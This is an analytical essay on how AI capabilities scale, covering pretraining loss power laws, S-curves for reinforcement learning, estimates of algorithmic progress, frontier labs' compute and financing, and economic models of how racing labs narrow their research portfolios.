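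If both grow together, the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law: every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same percentage. The percentage depends on an exponent that varies between studies. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 and give 0.154 for the 2022 work. Those values imply the following:

| Compute | Loss above the floor, exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
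|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 81% | 70% |
| 100 times | 65% | 49% |
| 1,000 times | 53% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 28% | 12% |

This isn't an S-curve, because it has no slow start and no inflection point. Each unit of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, but every tenfold increase still reduces it. If compute grows exponentially, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage each year for as long as someone pays for the compute.

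Many people thought pretraining had flattened in late 2024. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines that autumn declaring scaling dead, and then widespread disappointment with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Ge and colleagues' two-part model puts the inflection point for base capabilities in the same period.

OpenAI's own figures show that pretraining had not stopped yielding improvements. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models on private code since GPT-3.5. It started at about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see a remarkable acceleration in this decline over roughly the past year. More compute, better data or better algorithms could each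 explain it. In reply, Kaplan (2026) showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic's loss has kept falling too. The two companies use different test code, so their numbers aren't comparable. Nobody knows how much further loss can fall, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

### Repeated data does have a ceiling

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each token once. When good text runs short, developers train on the same text several times. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives a common formula for what the repeats are worth:

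effective data = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes over them, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, for example, four passes are worth as much as 3.7U fresh tokens, 40 passes are worth about 15U, and no number of passes is worth more than 16U.

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, which can make its performance worse. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used only 200 million tokens, and the loss began to rise after enough passes. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that larger models tolerate less repetition of a fixed set of text. A model with 127 million parameters tolerated about 15 passes, but one with 2 billion tolerated only 4. The tolerance doesn't shrink if the supply of unique text grows with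 the model.

Better training methods can also push back the data limit. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes experiments in which strong regularisation (which discourages memorising) and ensembles (which combine several models) kept improving results well past the point where ordinary training fails. A data shortage would therefore flatten the gains from today's pretraining methods and give researchers a reason to replace them.

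### Reinforcement learning fits an S-curve, one run at a time

RL looks much more like the textbook case. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked how often they solved 1,000 others held back from training. They fitted this formula to the pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

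C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate's ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The formula is the same logistic curve, with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), including 100,000 for its largest run. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half. Of the several training recipes compared, the team's own, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling, at a pass rate of 61%. That is well short of 100%, so the curve isn't flattening just because the model has solved nearly all the test problems.

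For ScaleRL, B is about 2, so compute has to rise about ninefold to go from 10% to 90% of the possible gain. In pretraining, the same ninefold increase removes only 18% to 29% of the loss above the floor. An RL run therefore approaches its limit after a much smaller increase in compute than pretraining does, at least when the model and the set of problems are fixed, as the formula assumes.

Khatri and colleagues also tested which design choices raise the ceiling and which only bring it closer:

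| Change | Ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Little or no gain |
| Newer training objective (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Higher | Faster |
| Room for longer reasoning (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | Higher | Slower at first |
| More problems per training step | Higher | Slower at first |
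| Letting chips generate answers and train without waiting for each other | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising the scores | About the same | Slightly faster |

Longer reasoning and larger batches perform worse in short experiments but better in long ones, so a lab that chose its methods from short tests alone would reject them.

The distinction between ceiling and speed is less firm than the table suggests. When the team started from the complete ScaleRL recipe and removed one improvement at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. Even the precise arithmetic, which had added nine percentage points on its own, made little difference to the smaller model once the other improvements were in place. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists precision and the training objective among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, and data, architecture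 and the quality of the automatic grader among those that can change the ceiling. Because the ceiling depends on the whole recipe, it is hard to attribute it to any one component.

### Later work found the ceiling hard to see

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the S-curve against a simpler rule in which every doubling of RL compute adds the same gain. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over those first steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

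Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also reports a straight line for pass rate, in a much larger commercial system. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the line has to bend eventually, but there is disagreement about where. The time-horizon data had the same problem. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that only their smallest model had trained long enough to show a ceiling.

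Their study is more useful as evidence of how pretraining and RL are linked. They trained models of up to a billion parameters to play chess, first on human games and then by RL on puzzles, so that they could vary both stages with little compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. For the smallest model, the pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling on performance after RL. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern for the level and speed of improvement.

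So each better pretrained model gives RL a new, higher curve. That would explain why, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), scores on some benchmarks soon reach a stable ceiling set by model size, whereas the ceiling in mathematics has kept rising. RL compute also had plenty of room to grow. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute on RL for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, and that OpenAI's RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Starting from DeepSeek's share, a 27-fold increase would bring RL compute level with pretraining compute, and that would take less than two jumps of OpenAI's size. This is why *METR Time Horizons* expected the extra speed from RL to be temporary.

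### Computing power spent on the answer

A reasoning model usually does better when it works for longer, though with the steeply diminishing returns that Ord describes.

The crudest way to spend more is to let the model try again. If its chance of success is p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

On a puzzle task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues measured an average success rate of 3.8% per attempt, but the model solved only 34% of the puzzles in 1,024 attempts. Its successes were concentrated on some puzzles, and the others were nearly out of reach. If every puzzle had a 3.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, a thousand attempts would have made success practically certain. After RL on mathematics problems, the share solved in 1,024 attempts rose to 51%. On several mathematics tests, RL improved the first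 attempt but reduced the number of problems the model could solve in 1,024. The gains from extra attempts therefore have a ceiling too, which training determines. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the right answer.

Teams of agents are the main addition of 2026. Meta describes three directions for scaling (pretraining, RL and reasoning at answer time) and pursues the last partly by running several agents in parallel. Its model performed better with several agents than with a single agent that reasoned for longer, and the user's wait was similar. *Life After Llama* describes this and the "Agent Swarm" of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 as part of an emerging pattern in which developers train a model to direct other agents instead of training ever larger single models.

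It is debatable whether teams of agents count as a new curve. The agents are usually copies of existing models, so a team is partly another way to make more attempts. Learning to divide up work might be a separate skill with its own room for growth, but Meta's comparison shows only that teams help, not how far the gain extends.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release, would be a clearer break, though there is no curve to fit yet. *METR Time Horizons* lists it as an open problem whose solution could speed up progress.

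### Many small steps or a few large ones?

Studies of algorithmic progress estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, whatever the cause. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows much greater uncertainty. It collects estimates for pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its own best guess, which includes later training stages, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

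A steady halving suggests a steady stream of inventions. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain, about 20% of nine years' progress on a logarithmic scale.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a very different answer by experiment. First they trained small models with one component changed at a time. Most of the changes researchers had adopted saved less than half the compute, and all the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Next they compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the leading design for text before 2017. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew, so its advantage was not a fixed number. They put it at around 77-fold for the compute budgets of 2017 and much more for those of 2023. Their breakdown for 2023 is:

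| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

On this account, two changes produced 88% of the gain, and both help more at larger scale. Much of the apparent stream of inventions was one invention that became more useful as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all against a standard transformer.

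The 352 figure is a long extrapolation, though. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute levels in question. Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. The two changes still get most of the credit if the estimated difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the slopes stay constant. The study also leaves out RL and everything else since 2023.

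Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) covers the years after the transformer became the dominant architecture. They combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from each of those years. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their models were also small, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones. They also think that efficiency understates the value of the work on models, much of which went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

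These results are compatible. In both studies, improvements to the transformer since 2019 were modest at small scale, and Patel and Han didn't test the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for the largest share of gains in the other breakdown. If better data produced most of the gains after 2019, the limits of data become more important. The data sets Patel and Han compared were mostly better selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much selecting from a fixed stock can help. They did not test synthetic data, which models generate and which might enlarge the stock.

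### Can anyone count the curves?

Pretraining, RL and answer-time compute all have recognisable starting dates, which curve fitting alone can't provide. But pretraining has no S-shape, RL has a different ceiling for every recipe, and answer-time compute depends on the other two. A series of S-curves in which each method flattens and the next takes over does not describe them well. For example, pretraining loss at OpenAI was falling faster two years after reasoning models arrived.

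These curves depend heavily on one another. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the common view that RL mostly makes a pretrained model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. RL can't reward a success that never occurs, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) suggests that RL began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to succeed now and then. The common view is probably too strong, although RL still starts from what pretraining produced. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, 12.7% of the answers after RL used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts before RL, though more attempts might have turned it up. Shen and colleagues saw RL bring out correct chess moves that had been nearly absent, and also reinforce wrong ones.

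This complicates estimates of how much stacked S-curves yield together. Ge and colleagues multiply their two curves, but measured gains tend to fall short of the product. Gundlach and colleagues' separate improvements multiply to 21.7-fold but gave only 7.9-fold together. Patel and Han's gains from data and models multiply to about 44-fold, but their joint estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. In both cases, the combination delivered roughly 70% of the doublings that multiplication would predict. Forecasts that multiply the promised gains of several new methods are therefore likely to be too high.

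The relation between pretraining and RL best fits the growth model, discussed earlier, in which one S-curve sets the ceiling for another. Within a single RL run, the S-curve is useful and even predictive. Across the industry, developers keep starting new runs on better models with longer reasoning, and the successive ceilings merge into a much smoother trend. Someone could count two curves since 2019, or dozens, and each count would lead to a different estimate of when the next one will arrive.

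The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the clearest recorded case of one AI method replacing another, yet LSTMs had not plateaued. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, they kept improving with compute, though less steeply than transformers, and the difference was small at the smallest scales. A successor to the transformer could likewise show little advantage today, or even perform worse, until someone trains it with enough compute.

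## How much of the growth is bought with rising spending, and who controls the money?

The transformer keeps improving as developers give it more compute. Ord attributes the steady pace of AI progress to exponential growth in that compute and the money spent on it. On this view, capability rises only with the logarithm of resources.

### Why each step costs more

Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute raises a model's score by one step, so that

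score = log₁₀ C

where C is the amount of compute and starts at 1. A lab that multiplies its compute by ten each year gains one step a year, and its scores form a straight line. But the first step takes 9 extra units of compute, the second 90 and the third 900. Now let compute grow more slowly from year 3:

| Growth of compute after year 3 | Score in year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 10-fold a year | 3 | 6 | 9 |
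| 3.2-fold a year | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 1.49-fold a year | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The score rises more slowly but has no ceiling as long as compute keeps growing. If it followed an S-curve in compute, it would flatten however much the lab spent.

The line stays straight, though, only if compute grows by a constant factor each year. If the lab instead adds 1,000 units every year from year 3, the fourth step takes nine years and the fifth another ninety. The same arithmetic applies to time horizons, except that each step multiplies the horizon rather than adding to it.

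### What the growth costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that, as of 5 November, training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs had grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar had risen 49% a year since 2023. Together, the increases in spending and performance per dollar imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the reported rate. Counted in doublings, about three quarters of that growth comes from bigger budgets and the rest from cheaper computing.

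If budgets stopped growing, training compute would therefore grow at about a quarter of its old rate. The effect on capability depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it slows in step with compute, so a time horizon that doubles every four months would start to double every 16. If algorithms instead kept making each unit of compute three times as effective every year, an assumption made in one reply to Ord, the time horizon would double about every seven months. On these assumptions, growing budgets account for somewhere between 45% and 75% of the pace at which the time horizon grows.

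But spending on training can't explain why progress sped up. The ECI score of the best models has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reports a single fivefold trend in training compute across both periods, although data on closed models are thin after early 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which training figures don't include. Extra spending may have paid for part of the speed-up, but only after researchers found a method worth funding.

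The labs' spending has grown roughly in line with these trends. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

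Much of this money goes to the technology companies that build the data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. All four plan to spend more in 2026 than they did at the start of the year:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of October |
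|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

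### Which limit comes first?

Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year and will reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

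Frontier labs have also been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Labs can't keep outgrowing the world's chip supply for long. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than during the 2023 surge.

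*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from Epoch AI, gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the chip industry. For their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the world's capital spending on AI would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Five doublings would bring it to nearly a third of world output if output stayed the same.

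Epoch AI expects frontier labs to slow down within a few years unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because even a constant budget buys more chips each year. Epoch AI is more optimistic on its dashboard, where it says training compute and costs appear set to keep growing through 2030.

Money could run short before chips do. The Information has described capital as the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and it puts the total investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

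Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term, based on Anthropic's borrowing. Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors have since agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google similarly backs a further $15.2 billion of data-centre loans.

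Lenders without Broadcom's protection receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The gap gives a rough sense of the protection's value but overstates it, because the unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment.

So a leading lab could borrow huge sums with backing from powerful suppliers. But The Information drew on a discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. These are smaller companies that rent out AI computing, and capital may well be scarcer for them.

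Power and construction mainly delay new data-centre capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so decisions made in late 2026 will largely determine supply in late 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates upfront costs of $38 billion per gigawatt, so ten more gigawatts would cost about $380 billion upfront.

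### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to make up for part of the loss. Whitfill and colleagues predict a larger slowdown, proportional to the slowdown in compute growth. They estimate the ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's past record.

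Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The line still flattened slightly at the top. They consider the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

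A slowdown delays distant milestones most. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months, and its growth rate halves two years from now. A milestone four doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away is a year late, and one ten away is three years late. Their forecast shows the same pattern, with month-long tasks delayed by four years at a 50% success rate and by seven years at 80%.

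Part of this forecast is already out of date. The model assumes that time horizons grow at a constant rate, but their doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four without a comparable acceleration in compute. At the current pace, models will reach month-long tasks at a 50% success rate by mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins around 2028. The delay would then affect only longer tasks and higher success rates. It would also be smaller if the number of human or AI researchers kept growing quickly, since the main model leaves out their contribution to better algorithms.

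### Who has the compute and the capital?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Dividing by Epoch AI's reference figure of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide gives each lab's share:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
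|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

At the end of 2025, the frontier labs together had about 38% of the world's AI compute, and their share was rising. If companies took longer to install new chips and only 12 million were running, their share would be about half. Much of the rest probably served smaller language-model companies and other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, image generation and robotics.

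OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Google competes with Anthropic but also supplies it with chips and supports the loans for its data centres. Chinese companies operate on a smaller scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

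Private investors have also put most of their money into a few companies. OpenAI raised $122 billion by March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. By Crunchbase's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the robotaxi company Waymo received nearly two thirds of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of that year. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the spring and went public in November. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its market value at about $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth about $1.95 trillion, including its rocket and satellite businesses.

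Companies also built nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford's AI Index.

Investors can fund a lab without controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reserves 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. A separate trust elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Outside shareholders can't easily redirect Anthropic's research, so they mainly influence how much more money it can raise.

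### How labs divide their compute

The training run that produces a released model takes only a small part of a lab's research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before selling shares:

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
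|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending goes to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never release. These shares are estimates with wide error margins. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, and without that model's family, MiniMax's final-run share would be around 12%. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

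Denain and Wu had expected companies that trail the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether they were right.

Serving customers is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also reports projections that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses.

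If final training runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they used only about 5% of its total compute, while experiments and other research used another 45%. On reported compute spending of $16 billion, that 45% would be roughly $7 billion, a very large budget for finding new methods. But the figure doesn't separate tests of a new architecture from small adjustments to the existing one, so we can learn little from it about how widely OpenAI is searching.

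### How long will investors keep paying?

The largest spenders are running out of spare cash. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at all except Microsoft. If their spending keeps outpacing their income, they will have to borrow more or draw on their reserves, and shareholders will have to accept it.

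Anthropic's commitments depend even more on future growth. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion for compute, against $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion and then $16.8 billion. Percentage growth slowed in the latest quarter, but if revenue kept rising at that quarter's rate, it would reach an annual pace of about $300 billion within a year. The plan is therefore feasible, though a few disappointing quarters could change that.

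If investors pulled back, the same few companies would be affected together. If Anthropic stopped paying for its chips and data centres, Broadcom and Google would lose business and might also have to compensate the lenders. Because data centres take about two years to build, compute would keep growing for a while after investors pulled back, and capability might too.

A lab that lost its investors' support could move chips from research to paying customers if demand held up. This could make it profitable within months, but it would leave less compute for experiments, including those that might lead to a new method.

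## Why might a race among a few labs narrow research?

Frontier labs can afford to test many alternatives to their current methods, but whether they do depends partly on what they expect their rivals to do. Since the 1980s, economists have built models of this choice, mostly for companies racing to patent an invention. Several models predict that rivals will choose projects that are too similar, while others predict that rivalry leads them to choose more different projects. The predictions differ largely because of a few assumptions, and simple arithmetic shows which ones matter.

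### Why rivals choose similar projects

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) assume that society doesn't care who solves a problem, but each research team wants to be the one that does. In their model, two teams each choose a project from a range of approaches. The more similar the projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more. Only the better result has any value, and the team that produces it gets the whole reward.

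When a team takes a different approach from its rival, the two are less likely to fail together, which benefits society. But part of that benefit goes to the rival, which is now more likely to succeed if the team fails. The team ignores the rival's share of the benefit, so it stays closer to the rival's approach than is best for society.

Suppose each AI lab can follow path A or path B. Path A works with probability 0.5, and path B works with probability 0.3 whether or not A works. Labs on the same path succeed or fail together, and all labs that succeed share a prize of 100.

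If two labs both choose A, each has an expected prize of 25. A lab that switches to B gets the whole prize if B works and A fails, and half of it if both work. Its expected prize is 22.5, so both labs stay on A. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is then 0.5, compared with 0.65 if one lab pursued each path. Switching would lower a lab's expected prize by only 2.5 and raise its rival's by 17.5, from 25 to 42.5. A single owner of both labs would count both effects and put one lab on each path.

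If all three labs pursue A, each expects 16.7, but a lab that switches to B expects 20. One lab switches, so the chance of success rises to 0.65. In this example, two rivals search too narrowly, and either a merger or a third competitor would broaden the search. Concentration and racing are therefore different forces, although complaints about the AI race often treat them as the same.

### How the result depends on the numbers

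If N labs are all on path A, which works with probability p, one of them will move to B only if B's chance of working is greater than

p / (p + N(1 − p))

This gives the following minimum chances for B:

| Chance that A works | 2 labs | 3 labs | 5 labs | 10 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 80% | 67% | 57% | 44% | 29% |

The more reliable the current method is, the better an alternative has to be before any rival lab tries it. A single owner with an idle team would try the alternative however small its chance of success, because another team on the current method would add nothing. Competing labs would therefore neglect alternatives most while the current S-curve is steep and turn to them as it flattens, which may be too late if an alternative needs years of preparation.

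Long shots do particularly badly in a race. Suppose there is also a path C that works with probability 0.1, while A stays at 0.5 and B at 0.3. A single owner would put a third team on C, but in a race no lab would try it until there were 15 labs.

These results hold only if one path is better or cheaper than the others. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) shows that neither companies nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake. If B also worked half the time, a lab that switched from A to B would expect 37.5 instead of 25, so the two labs would choose different paths without any encouragement.

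The outcome also depends on what each lab gets when both succeed. The example gives them 50 each. If a price war left each with 30 instead, staying on A would be worth 15 and switching to B 19.5, so the labs would split between A and B. They would do so whenever each would get less than about 43. This fits the theory in *The road not taken* (Letina 2016), where more intense competition leads to more varied projects and less duplication.

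But if the market is large enough for both labs to earn 80, staying is worth 40 and switching only 27. AI may be closer to this case for now, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled during 2026 while it competed directly with OpenAI using the same method.

### Large labs can still race

Real frontier labs have many teams, which ought to reduce this narrowing. If each of the two labs had two teams, it would put one on each path, because a second team on path A adds nothing. Each lab's expected payoff would then be 32.5.

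Now suppose extra effort on A does matter, because the lab with more teams there finishes first and takes the whole prize if A works. A lab's expected prize is then:

| | Rival covers both paths | Rival puts both teams on A |
|---|---|---|
| Lab covers both paths | 32.5 | 15 |
| Lab puts both teams on A | 50 | 25 |

Whatever the rival does, a lab gains by putting both teams on A. Both labs do so and expect 25 each, although both would be better off if they covered both paths. A larger budget therefore widens the search only if the lab can spare resources without losing the main race. Scaling makes this difficult because chips used to test an unusual architecture aren't available to train the next model.

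Investors may add to the pressure. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder, who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence (SSI), says companies love scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". A company that buys more data and compute for pretraining knows it will get something, but it has no such assurance when it tells researchers to discover something.

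This is in tension with another of Dasgupta and Maskin's results, that racing teams often take too much risk. Suppose one team's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5, and its rival can choose either the same range or a range from 3 to 6. If the winner's reward equals the quality of its result, the wider range raises the rival's expected reward by 0.28. The expected quality of the best result rises by only 0.22, because the other team's expected reward falls by 0.06.

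So a pure winner-takes-all race should encourage long shots, if they offer a large enough chance of an outstanding result. Labs have less reason to gamble when second place pays well and they must keep raising money. The caution Sutskever describes may come more from how labs raise money than from the race itself.

Sutskever also argued that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. If he is right, the incentive to play safe should weaken. But pretraining has kept improving since that interview, so investors still have a reason to prefer scaling as the safer bet.

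### Races towards quick results and popular problems

Besides competing for a single prize, companies choose which inventions to attempt, and racing can distort that choice even when they capture the full value of what they invent. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two distortions. Companies race towards easy but less valuable discoveries, which can make the market too cautious, and they choose difficult projects when they can keep more of the value, which can make it too radical.

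*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives an example from a pandemic. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, but whichever comes second loses half its value because the other already exists. The total value is 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does.

But the treatment is quicker to develop. A company that invents something first gets its full value, whereas it has only a one-in-N chance of winning the next race against N − 1 rivals. Each company therefore cares more about being first as the number of rivals grows. The distortion in the model is proportional to N − 1, so companies would choose better projects if they had fewer competitors. Adding a third lab therefore increases the distortion here, although it helped in the two-path example.

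They estimate that in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, a planner would have put 74% more companies to work on vaccines than actually did such work. That gap falls to an estimated 10.2% if companies earn the full social value of their inventions, so racing was a much smaller problem than the difficulty of profiting from a vaccine's full benefit.

In AI, improving the transformer slightly might take months, while replacing it might take years. Each improvement also raises the standard a replacement has to beat, just as a treatment lowers the value of a later vaccine. The Covid estimates can't be used to measure this effect in AI, because the products and customers are very different.

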